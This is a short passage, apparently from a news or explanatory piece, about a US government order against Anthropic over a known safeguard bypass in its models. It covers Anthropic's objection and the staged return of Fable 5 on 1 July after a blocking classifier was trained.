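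Even then, people may disagree about whether the command was justified. The US government defended its order to Anthropic by pointing to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Users regained access in stages, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass before making Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.
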